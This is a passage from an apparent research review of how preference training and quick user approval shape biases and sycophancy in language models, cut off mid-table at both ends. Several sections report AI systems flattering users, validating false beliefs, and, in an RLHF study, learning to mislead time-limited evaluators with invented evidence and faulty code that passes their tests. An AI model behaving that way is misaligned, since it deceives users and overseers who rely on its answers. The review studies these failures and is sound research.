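|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy favouring the dearer product | −0.15 | −0.13 | −0.02 | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| Decoy favouring the cheaper product | −0.17 | −0.08 | 0.08 | −0.05 | −0.03 |
| Certainty | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
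| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.31 |

Itzhak and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning and RLHF both introduce such biases or strengthen existing ones. Their evidence is stronger for instruction tuning than for RLHF. Mistral's developers used only instruction tuning on the version tested, so preference labels can't explain its higher scores. The evidence on RLHF comes from a single pair of OpenAI models, which may differ in other ways that the company hasn't published.

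A score near zero also doesn't mean that a model chose well. In the decoy tests, the base GPT-3 almost always picked whichever option came last, and a model that ignores the prices can't be misled by them. In the logic test, the GPT models that judged arguments more accurately also had higher bias scores, except for GPT-4, which was more accurate and less biased.

Results from Mistral's base model are a more specific reason for doubt. When the researchers showed the format by adding a few unrelated questions to the prompt, such as whether to choose a white or a black shirt, the model's certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about what the instruction-tuned version had scored without examples. The base model apparently had the bias already and showed it once the format was clear. The other base models' scores stayed low, however, so this doesn't explain the whole difference.

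Some of the errors were unlike those people make. Flan-T5, an instruction-tuned version of Google's T5, chose the more expensive of two products nearly every time. When the researchers added a decoy that was worse and even more expensive, the model sometimes chose the decoy.

### Swapping the fine-tuning data

If biases come from the fine-tuning data, two base models fine-tuned on the same examples should develop similar biases. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested this with T5 and OLMo, an open model with published training data. The original developers had fine-tuned T5 on Flan, a collection of more than 1,000 language tasks, and OLMo on Tulu 2, a set of conversations. On valid arguments, T5's belief bias rose from −0.03 to 0.50, while OLMo's fell from 0.04 to −0.32.

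The researchers fine-tuned each base model on each dataset three times, with different random seeds, producing 12 models. They measured 32 biases in each. For 30 of these, they used tests from a set of 30,000 that Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) had built and tried on 20 models in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*. Most of the questions in that set put the model in the position of a manager. Some test anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls people's estimates towards it. For example, one version of a question asks what share of a budget to allocate to some purpose, and the other first asks whether the share should be more than 74%.

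Each model had a list of 32 scores, and the researchers calculated how far apart the lists were. They also calculated a silhouette score, which is roughly the difference between the two distances in the table divided by the larger one. A score of 1 means the groups are perfectly separate, and 0 means no separation.

| How the models are grouped | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups | Silhouette score |
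|---|---|---|---|
| By base model | 1.18 | 1.33 | 0.104 |
| By fine-tuning data | 1.24 | 1.28 | 0.028 |
| At random | 1.25 | 1.27 | 0.014 |

Models with the same base had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned showed the same pattern. Itzhak and colleagues infer that pretraining, the initial training on text, creates latent biases, and that fine-tuning affects how strongly they appear. Fine-tuning may well have raised the scores in the 2023 result, but the biases that emerged depended more on the base model than on the fine-tuning examples.

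The effect is modest, though. A silhouette score of 0.104 means that models with the same base were still almost as far apart as models with different ones. T5 and OLMo also have different architectures, so not every difference between them comes from their training text. To save money, the researchers used only 350,000 of Flan's 15 million examples and trained only a small set of added weights, which could make the data's influence look smaller than it is. Most importantly, the experiment doesn't test RLHF, because the datasets they swapped contained examples for the models to imitate, not preference labels.

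A chatbot that makes a human mistake did not necessarily learn it from annotators, because the text it was pretrained on is full of human choices and reasoning. *Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models* supports this with preliminary evidence that models with no fine-tuning or human feedback could also favour an option that had done well relative to its past alternatives over one that paid more in absolute terms.

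### Moral advice that depends on the wording

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared language models with three samples of people, numbering 285, 474 and 491, and found a bias that the people didn't have. Such a bias is harder to attribute to human text. The models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. The first sample of people was representative of the United States and considered 22 dilemmas. Thirteen were moral dilemmas, such as whether to report unethical practices at work, and nine set self-interest against the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*).

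People often judge harm they cause by acting more harshly than equal harm they allow by doing nothing. The models had a stronger version of this omission bias and usually recommended inaction in the moral dilemmas. In the dilemmas about the common good, they were more altruistic than people. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, the models chose the altruistic option 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before, but about half the time when it meant acting. People chose it about half the time in both cases.

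The second study reworded the dilemmas and found that most of the models also leaned towards answering "no". Suppose a user is on an important call when their roommate needs help. We can ask a model either whether the user should leave the call to help, or whether the user should stay on the call instead of helping. A model that answers "no" 60% of the time to both questions recommends leaving in 40% of cases under the first wording and 60% under the second. On average it favours neither action nor inaction, but its advice changes by 20 percentage points because of the wording alone. A model that answers "no" 90% of the time to the first question and 50% to the second recommends leaving in 10% and 50% of cases, so it also has an omission bias.

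The third study used everyday dilemmas from the online forum Reddit. 404 Media reports that the average gap between "yes" and "no" was 4.6 percentage points for people and 9.8 to 33.7 for the four models.

To look for the source of the biases, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The chatbot version had both biases. The base model had neither, and nor did Centaur, a version that other researchers had fine-tuned on people's choices in psychology experiments. Chatbot training therefore apparently produced the lean towards "no", which training on people's choices did not. This is some of the clearest evidence that fine-tuning can do something other than copy human behaviour, although it comes from one family of models, and chatbot training combines instruction tuning with preference training.

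Maier told Dolan that people's ratings of a model's answers aren't enough to detect and prevent such biases. One reason is that an annotator normally sees answers to only one wording of a question. Advice to stay on the call and advice to leave it can each look sensible, so only someone who sees the answers to both wordings will notice that the model has contradicted itself.

### Finding the stage of training responsible

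The developers of the open models OLMo 3 and 3.1 released a copy after each training stage, so the effects of instruction tuning can be separated from those of preference training. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) used these copies to trace a bias towards harmless options. In OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct, the bias didn't change during instruction tuning but rose sharply when the developers trained the model on preference pairs with DPO. In a version of OLMo 3 built for reasoning, which went through the same stages, the bias stayed close to the base model's throughout.

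The difference probably comes from the preference pairs used in training. The Instruct model's pairs ranked chat responses, and so reflected how an assistant should behave, while the reasoning model's pairs contrasted strong and weak reasoning. Preference training can therefore change a model's choices even when instruction tuning does not, but the effect depends on what the preferences are about. Developers also usually want a model to favor harmless options, but not to be swayed by decoys.

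In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) ran a similar check on gambles and found no systematic effect of DPO or of later training with automatically checked answers. They suggest that the chat and reasoning versions of OLMo diverged during the initial fine-tuning on examples. So the best evidence that preference training changes choices is about an assistant's conduct, and there is still little evidence that it causes the classic errors with money and probability.

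### More cooperative than people

If preference training mainly teaches a model how an assistant should behave, the model may act better than people do. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o's play in economic games with that of 112 people from an earlier study.

One game is a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move. In one version, each player gets 45 points if both cooperate and 15 if both defect. If only one cooperates, that player gets 10 and the other gets 90. When asked what other players would do, GPT-4o estimated on average that a second player would cooperate 63% of the time if the first player cooperated and 32% of the time if the first player defected. By these estimates, a first player would average about 32 points by cooperating (0.63 × 45 + 0.37 × 10) and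 39 by defecting (0.32 × 90 + 0.68 × 15). Yet GPT-4o cooperated as first player 94% of the time, while people did so 18% of the time.

The table gives averages over six versions of the prisoner's dilemma and, in its last row, six versions of a game about splitting money:

| Choice | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates as first player | 30% | 97% |
| Cooperates after the other player has cooperated | 31% | 98% |
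| Cooperates after the other player has defected | 6% | 2% |
| Offers an equal split | 51% | 96% |

When playing first, people cooperated 18% to 43% of the time, depending on the payoffs, while GPT-4o always cooperated at least 94% of the time. Telling it that a point was worth $5,000 instead of 50 cents made no difference. It was neither imitating typical players nor trying to win the most points.

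Lu and colleagues suggest that general training for helpfulness and harmlessness may explain GPT-4o's tendency to put others first. This fits the difference between what people do and what they approve of, because an annotator who would defect for money might still prefer an assistant that cooperates. But nobody tested the base model behind GPT-4o, and GPT-4o had no real money at stake. OpenAI's small reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini almost never cooperated, though they did accept offers in the money-splitting game, where refusing would have lost them points.

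GPT-4o also predicted more cooperation from others than people show. Across the six versions of the prisoner's dilemma, it estimated a 53% chance that another player would cooperate when moving first and a 67% chance when responding to cooperation. People cooperated 30% and 31% of the time in those positions, and their estimates of one another were close, at 33% and 28%. Lu and colleagues didn't tell GPT-4o who the other players were, so its estimates may not have been about typical people. Even so, it cooperated far more often than it predicted others would.

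### Which errors remain in reasoning models

Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, have largely stopped making the classic errors when the right answer can be calculated. Ge and colleagues gave 20 models and 360 people choices between gambles, and varied the order of the options and whether the prompt described gains or losses. The choices of GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of a hypothetical agent that always maximises its average payoff. The correlation was below 0.5 for the leading chat models and 0.14 for people.

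The chat models didn't choose much like people either. Among the leading models, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest correlation with people's choices, at 0.42. Switching between gains and losses affected chat models considerably more than it affected people. But the test used only three basic pairs of gambles, which the researchers had picked to bring out cases where people don't maximise their payoff, so the low figure for people is weak evidence about everyday decisions.

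Comparisons of open models with and without extra training in mathematical reasoning suggest that this training made most of the difference. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, likewise found that models satisfied von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms more often when they reasoned before answering. Their main reasoning model, the small Qwen3-4B, showed little sign of weighing losses more heavily than gains. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) estimated that nine models gave losses 0.88 to 1.59 times the weight of equal gains. People typically give losses about twice the weight.

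Models still depart from payoff maximisation in other ways. When two options had the same average payoff, the nine models preferred the certain one. Tak and colleagues found that reasoning models almost always avoided gambles with unknown odds, even when the prompt gave no reason to expect worse odds. They also found that models valued things less when they owned them, the reverse of the mug experiment's effect.

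The results are much worse for questions of judgement. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on 30 items from the battery by Malberg and colleagues. Every model showed anchoring, with an average score of 0.16, which means that an irrelevant number would move an answer on an 11-point scale by about 1.6 points. Framing also affected every model, with an average score of −0.34, but in the opposite direction from its effect on people.

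Reasoning models were no less biased than comparable models that answered directly, and more reasoning didn't reliably reduce bias. But the study covered only a narrow range of reasoning lengths, so its results are weak evidence about models that reason at length. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens of reasoning regardless of how many the researcher allowed, and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged at most 620. Because the study used only five items for each bias, a statistical test clearly supports only the findings on anchoring and framing.

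Kraishan suggests that heavy preference training may have pushed models past neutrality into the opposite error, but the study didn't compare models before and after such training. A score of zero also isn't always the right target. The average score for loss aversion was −0.59, but according to Kraishan, an agent that maximised its average payoff would also score below zero on those items. Some researchers, including Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, question the target more generally.

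Shopping experiments raise the same difficulty. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), every model, like people, chose the premium product more often when the prompt emphasised pleasure instead of function. Calling the purchase a special treat instead of a normal one had the largest effect, but wanting something nicer for a treat is hardly a mistake. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) tested 17 models and found that ratings, prices and persuasive nudges affected them far more than they affected people. A higher rating raised GPT-4o Mini's chance of choosing a product by about 20 percentage points, more than four times the effect on people. This was one of the weaker effects among the models. Some reliance on ratings is sensible, but it is hard to say how much.

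### Memorised questions and changeable answers

Many of the original problems appear in textbooks and articles that a model may have read. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested models from 2023 and 2024 on well-known questions from psychology. On ten questions about beliefs, such as estimates of probability, newer and larger models were more often correct. Gemini 1.0 Pro got two right and Gemini 1.5 Pro got all ten. On six questions about preferences, newer and larger models answered more like people. Claude 2 matched the majority of people on one question and Claude 3 Opus on four.

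Bini and colleagues conjecture that RLHF accounts for part of the change in preferences. But memorized text could produce the same pattern. Textbooks usually give the correct answer to a question about probability, but for a question about preferences they usually report what most people chose. A model that had memorized both would look more rational on beliefs and more human on preferences, even if annotators had no influence on it. To reduce this risk, Ge and colleagues wrote gambles that resembled the classic ones but didn't repeat them, and in 2023 Itzhak and colleagues used new prices and invented words.

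Even when the questions are new, a model's answers can depend on their wording. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral judgements could change when the option labels were changed from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgements couldn't be upheld, because the way the options were presented had affected the answers.

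Such sensitivity can also distort comparisons before and after fine-tuning. In their 2023 study, Itzhak and colleagues judged base models by which of several set answers the models assigned the highest probability, but took the fine-tuned models' choices from the text they generated. If fine-tuning changes how a model responds to a label or a format, its bias score can change even when its handling of prices and probabilities doesn't. Testing every stage of one model's training with the same new problems, in many formats, would separate these two kinds of change much better.

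## Evidence from systems trained on users' immediate approval

Companies also train their systems on feedback from their own users, who click a thumbs-up, choose between two answers or keep coming back. Unlike most annotators, users judge answers to their own questions, but usually within seconds. It may take them weeks to find out whether advice about a quarrel or an illness was any good. Training on the quick reaction can therefore produce a system that people like at the time but wouldn't endorse later. Social media companies ran into this problem before chatbot developers did.

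### A user in two minds

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a person scrolling through posts or videos as having an impulsive self and a reflective self. With probability p, an item appeals to the impulsive self, and the user continues to the next item without thinking. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. The paper introduces the model with the example of a party guest who eats nearly all the potato chips in a bowl while hoping that someone will take the bowl away. A host who infers the guest's wishes from the nearly empty bowl will refill it.

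To the reflective self, an item is worth v on average and costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. After each item, the reflective self is still interested with probability q. Once it loses interest, further items are worth nothing but still cost W. On average,

items per session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

welfare per session = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In both formulas, the first term covers the time when the reflective self is interested, and the second covers the scrolling that follows. If the expected welfare is negative, the user doesn't open the app.

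Suppose W is 1 and q is 0.8. In the first case below, v is always 2, so the items differ only in how strongly they pull on the impulsive self. In the second case, v is 2 + 0.8p, so more gripping items are also better.

| p | Items per session | Welfare, first case | Welfare, second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 | 3.3 |
| 0.9 | 0 (user quits) | 0 | 0 |

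A platform that maximises session length in the first case will settle on a p of about 0.83. Sessions are then twice as long as at p = 0, but the user's welfare is zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p varies, the longest sessions always leave the user with zero welfare, whatever numbers are chosen, and the user abruptly quits if p rises any further. In the second case, raising p from 0 to 0.5 makes the user better off. That change lengthens sessions from five items to six in both cases, so the platform can't tell from session length whether it is helping the user.

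The platform in this model wants its users to be happy, and harms them only because it infers what they want from what they do. But Kleinberg and colleagues get a definite answer about users' welfare by stipulating that the reflective self's preferences are the user's real ones. Infante and colleagues' objection to assuming an inner rational agent applies here too, since a real person's reflective self may have no settled view of how many videos is enough.

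### What holds attention and what people say they want

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) examined whether the conflict exists on a real platform by studying 806 Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person. The algorithm ranked tweets by how likely the person was to reply, retweet, linger and so on. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the person about every tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

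People rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower, and those tweets were also much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so at least for politics, the ranking that increased time spent did not match what people said they wanted.

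Both differences in ratings are small, and the positive one counts against the view that ranking by engagement simply exploits people. Milli and colleagues also re-sorted each person's roughly 20 tweets by the stated ratings. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it had fewer tweets from the other political side. It contained about as much hostility towards that side as before. Asking people what they want can thus replace one bias with another, though the researchers point out that 20 tweets, half of them picked for engagement, left little civil disagreement to choose from. Participants stated their preferences in a survey straight after reading, and nobody asked them a month later whether they were glad to have read the tweets.

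### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A thumbs-up is closer to a stated preference than time spent is, but it is still a quick reaction. OpenAI gave such reactions more influence in an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, which it released on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April the company had decided this was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

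OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety, following its written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like the answers. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. It also included more recent data and changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations.

The update did well in the company's standard tests, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly worried about its tone. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the tests required before release measured it. The company released the update because of the positive signals from users, despite some testers' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

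OpenAI was in a position to know these facts about its own actions and test results, but its explanation of the cause is more tentative. In its "early assessment", each change had looked beneficial alone, but the combination may have tipped the model toward sycophancy. It believed that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Neither of its two posts reports a test that removed only the thumbs reward, which would be needed to show that the clicks were responsible.

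An invented example shows that the explanation is arithmetically plausible. Suppose the main signal scores an honest correction one point above a flattering answer, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 1.5 points higher. If the main signal has a weight of 0.8 and the thumbs signal 0.2, the correction leads by 0.5 points. If the weights are 0.5 each, the flattering answer leads by 0.25. By the policy formula with λ = 0.1, a model that started out giving both answers equally often would favour the correction by 148 to one under the first weights, and the flattering answer by 12 to one under the second. A signal that is useful in small amounts can therefore reverse a model's behaviour when its weight grows.

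In its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In the second, it promised to test for sycophancy before release, treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release even when user trials look good, take testers' impressions more seriously, and add an optional early trial for volunteers. Both posts came too early to show whether these changes worked.

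The episode is the clearest public case of a company releasing a sycophantic model because users approved of it. It is weaker evidence that users changed their minds, because the people who liked the model in the trial may have kept liking it while others complained.

### Approval that rises without accuracy

It is hard to prove that people who approve of flattery are wrong, because there is no correct answer to check their judgment against. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used two tasks that do have correct answers. In the first, a model answered a two-choice question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, a model wrote a program, and ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes to decide whether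 it worked. They could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

The researchers trained one question-answering model using a reward model fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena, and another using a reward model fitted to people's judgements of similar arguments. They had too few human judgements of programs to fit a reward model for programming, so they rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests. They chose this reward because students in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests to judge programs. It predicted the students' verdicts almost as well as other students' verdicts did (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

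| | Questions, Chatbot Arena reward | Questions, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 9.4 | 6.0 | 14.3 |
| Wrong verdicts before RLHF | 40.8% | 42.9% | 31.3% |
| Wrong verdicts after RLHF | 48.2% | 58.5% | 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | 46.7% | 41.0% | 29.6% |
| Wrong outputs approved after RLHF | 70.2% | 65.1% | 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy barely improved in any of the three setups. With the task-specific reward, readers were wrong more often than chance. Readers used the full three minutes both before and after training, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so neither group had become lazy. The models had become better at defending wrong answers. Before training, a model might begin by arguing for one answer and end by arguing for the other. Afterwards its arguments were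 more consistent, and the evidence it made up was more convincing. One reader cited economic statistics that looked invented as the reason for agreeing. The trained model's faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, probably caused the problem.

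The experiment used models of about 7 billion parameters, which were small even in 2024, and set tight time limits. Its programming result also doesn't come from training on human labels. Still, it goes further than the studies of reward models because it shows a policy exploiting the weaknesses of people who had no part in its training. The reading task also includes considered judgement, since the correct answers came from three to five people who had read the passage without a time limit. Its error rates therefore measure how far hurried approval departs from the unhurried judgement of different people.

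### Advice that takes the user's side

People increasingly ask chatbots questions that have no answer key. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave 11 chatbots 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that every one of these writers had. On average, the chatbots sided with the writer in 51% of cases. They included GPT-4o and are older than the leading models of late 2026.

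The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict from their past over eight turns with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. Those who received endorsement rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends. They also rated the answers about 9% better and were 13% more inclined to use the chatbot again. Of the letters participants wrote to the other person in a conflict, 75% contained an apology or an admission of fault after critical advice, compared with 50% after sycophantic advice.

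The users' approval and the effect on their opinions are therefore well established, but whether the advice harmed them is less clear. The study had no neutral chatbot, because people tended to read neutral answers as agreement, so the gap could come from the critical version lowering people's confidence as much as from the sycophantic one raising it. The forum's verdict gives an outside standard for the imagined conflicts, but nobody judged who was right in the real ones. The researchers had deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts, according to a 2025 preprint of the same work, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The study also measured intentions straight after the chat. Cheng and colleagues didn't follow anyone for long enough to find out whether they had reason to regret the advice, for example because they skipped an apology and lost a friend.

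### Liking, wanting and benefiting

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions of the same open model. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The versions ranged from cold and formal to warm, chatty and relationship-seeking. The researchers made them by adding or subtracting a fixed pattern in the model's internal activations, which let them control the strength of the behaviour.

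In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session they still favored the relationship-seeking versions, but by only 4 points, partly because they had come to find the relationship-avoiding ones more engaging. A developer who collected ratings only from first conversations, as is usual for preference data, would have overestimated the lasting advantage almost threefold. People also preferred moderate relationship-seeking to the strongest level, and they never found the relationship-seeking versions more helpful.

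Attachment developed differently. The relationship-seeking versions left people 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and this gap grew over the month. They also made people more interested in AI companionship. Meanwhile, people came to feel less understood by the AI. Kirk and colleagues compare this with research on dependence, in which people can go on wanting something they enjoy less and less. In their study, 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. About 28% would have fitted that description if changes in wanting and liking were unrelated, so the figure isn't alarming by itself. The random assignment gives better evidence. For every 23 people who got a relationship-seeking version instead of an avoiding one, about one more developed this pattern.

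After a month, the warmer versions had made no detectable difference to people's emotional health or social lives. This rules out a large benefit but doesn't show harm. The researchers measured how feelings changed, not whether anyone wished they had spent the time differently.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a later, larger set of experiments, with five studies and 3,075 people. By the end of one three-week study, participants who used a sycophantic chatbot were nearly as likely to take personal problems to it as to close friends and family, and they were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions. When people could choose between styles, most still chose the sycophantic one. This confirms Cheng and colleagues' finding that people prefer such chatbots, but these participants gave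 a different reason, saying they chose it because it made them feel most understood, not for the quality of its advice.

### Regret in real conversations

Regret is hard to study in an experiment, but some users express it without being asked. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for exchanges that could leave people with false beliefs or value judgements that weren't their own, or lead them to act against their values. Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of a distorted view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, usually because Claude had validated what the user already believed.

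In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk got a larger share of thumbs-up than average. Where there were signs that the harm had actually happened, approval depended on the kind of harm. It was below average when users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude wrote and then come back to say things like "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition. It stayed above average when users had adopted a false belief and acted on it, and most of them kept believing it.

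This is the most direct evidence that immediate approval and later endorsement can differ, but it is partly circular. The classifiers recognised a harmful action mainly by the user's regret, and someone who has just expressed regret is unlikely to click thumbs-up. The method also misses users who regretted the advice but never returned to say so. The result about false beliefs is a stronger reason to doubt that waiting longer for feedback would fix the problem, because people who remain deceived will keep approving. Sharma and colleagues also found that risky conversations became more common in the rated data between late 2024 and late 2025, but couldn't tell whether the models, the users or the kinds of people leaving ratings had changed.

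The studies differ in what they compare immediate approval with, and only a few asked or observed the same people later:

| Study | Immediate signal | Standard of comparison | Later judgement by the same people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kleinberg and colleagues | Session length | The reflective self's welfare | Assumed in the model |
| Milli and colleagues | Predicted engagement | Stated wishes in a survey | Not measured |
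| OpenAI | Thumbs clicks and user trials | The company's own rules and judgement | Not reported |
| Wen and colleagues | Verdicts within 3 or 10 minutes | Readers without a time limit; full program tests | Not measured |
| Cheng and colleagues | Ratings after one exchange | A forum's verdict; willingness to make amends | Not measured |
| Kirk and colleagues | Ratings in the first session | Ratings and wellbeing over four weeks | Liking measured, regret not |
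| Ibrahim and colleagues | Choice between styles | Satisfaction with social life over three weeks | Satisfaction measured |
| Sharma and colleagues | Thumbs clicks | Harm as judged by AI classifiers | Regret, if the user volunteered it |

### Whether users know what they are choosing

People who approve of a warm or agreeable answer aren't necessarily making a mistake. Somebody who has had a terrible day may want comfort, know they are getting it, and still be glad of it a year later. In *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a study of LGBTQ+ people who use chatbots for personal advice, some participants valued agreeable answers because they had no comparable human support. Others disliked this agreeableness, and one called the chatbot a "yes man". *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found a similar split in online discussions of ChatGPT.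 Users voiced serious concern about sycophancy in about 9.5% of the discussions, while some described it as emotional support or a safe place to try out ideas. Sharma and colleagues accept that the high approval in their data might reflect a lasting human wish to defer to others.

Ibrahim and colleagues' results are the best support for this view, because their participants distinguished between feeling understood and getting good advice, and chose feeling understood. A developer who trained the warmth out of a model would be overruling a choice that people could explain. Kirk and colleagues found that people disliked excessive warmth, which also suggests that users have some judgement about how much they want.

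This defence works less well for the participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, who often called the sycophantic chatbot "objective", "fair" or "honest". They apparently thought its opinion was impartial, and those who thought it more objective were swayed more. The defence fails completely for Wen and colleagues' readers, who earned more for finding the right answer and had no reason to want a wrong one. Approval is a poor guide to what people want when it rests on a false belief about the answer, and a better one when they know what they are getting.

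Like a preference label, a thumbs-up doesn't record the reason for it. Developers could learn more by asking users about comfort and accuracy separately. They could also tell users that a chatbot tends to take their side, then ask them what they prefer again after they have acted on its advice. Someone who still wants the flattery then has a considered preference for it, and a developer who removes it anyway needs a justification other than the user's wishes.

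## Methods that correct for human error, and objections to them

Since users' later regrets are hard to collect, researchers have looked for ways to correct for human errors during training. Any such method needs outside knowledge about the errors, because no one can tell from choices alone which were mistakes. That knowledge may come from another AI model, questions with known answers, or a simulation of what happens next.

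### Giving suspect labels less influence

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, use an AI model to look for errors like the one in Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's Linda problem. People read that Linda is 31, outspoken and very bright, studied philosophy, and cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They then say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most pick the second, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

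Ordinary reward modelling uses the same β, the rationality parameter, for every label. Horter and colleagues give each label its own:

1. An AI judge reads the question, the two answers and the annotator's choice, and estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a cognitive bias.
2. A formula turns D into a value of β between 0 and 1: β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D))). Here θ is a threshold, and k sets how sharply β falls around it.
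3. The developer fits the reward model with these values of β and trains the policy on its scores as usual.

In the larger of the two experiments, θ was 0.40 and k was 30. With these values, β drops sharply around θ, from 0.95 for a label with a D of 0.3 to 0.05 for one with a D of 0.5.

The judge assesses both the question and the annotator's choice, because a correct answer to a misleading question, such as the Linda problem, is a label worth keeping. On a small test, the trained model answered 54.6% of questions correctly when β depended on the choice, compared with 9.4% when β depended only on how likely the question was to mislead people and 9.9% when β was fixed.

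To see how β affects learning, let g be the reward of the chosen answer minus the reward of the rejected one. The loss for a label is the logarithm of 1 + exp(−βg), and the label pushes g upwards with a force of

β / (1 + exp(βg))

When g is zero, the force is β/2, which is 0.5 for a label with β = 1 and 0.05 for a label with β = 0.1.

Suppose three annotators get the Linda problem wrong and one gets it right. If β is 1 for all four labels, the fitted reward is higher for the wrong answer by ln 3, or 1.10. If the judge lowers β to 0.1 for the three suspect labels, the fitted reward is higher for the right answer by about 1.6. Lowering β to 0.1 for all four labels would still favour the wrong answer, and by a gap ten times larger.

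The method also needs some annotators to get the question right. β is never negative, so a suspect label never counts as a vote for the other answer. If all four annotators had made the mistake, the wrong answer would still score higher.

### Results with simulated annotators

Horter and colleagues used two existing sets of questions designed to expose biases. One has 205 questions, and they used about 29,000 questions on 29 biases from the other, a collection by Malberg and colleagues. They paired a correct answer to each question with a biased one and generated the preference labels themselves, without human annotators. They usually marked the biased answer as preferred in three labels out of four.

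The table shows how often a 7-billion-parameter model answered correctly on the larger set. Before this training, it was right 42.4% of the time.

| Biased labels for every correct one | Fixed β of 1 | β set by the judge |
|---|---|---|
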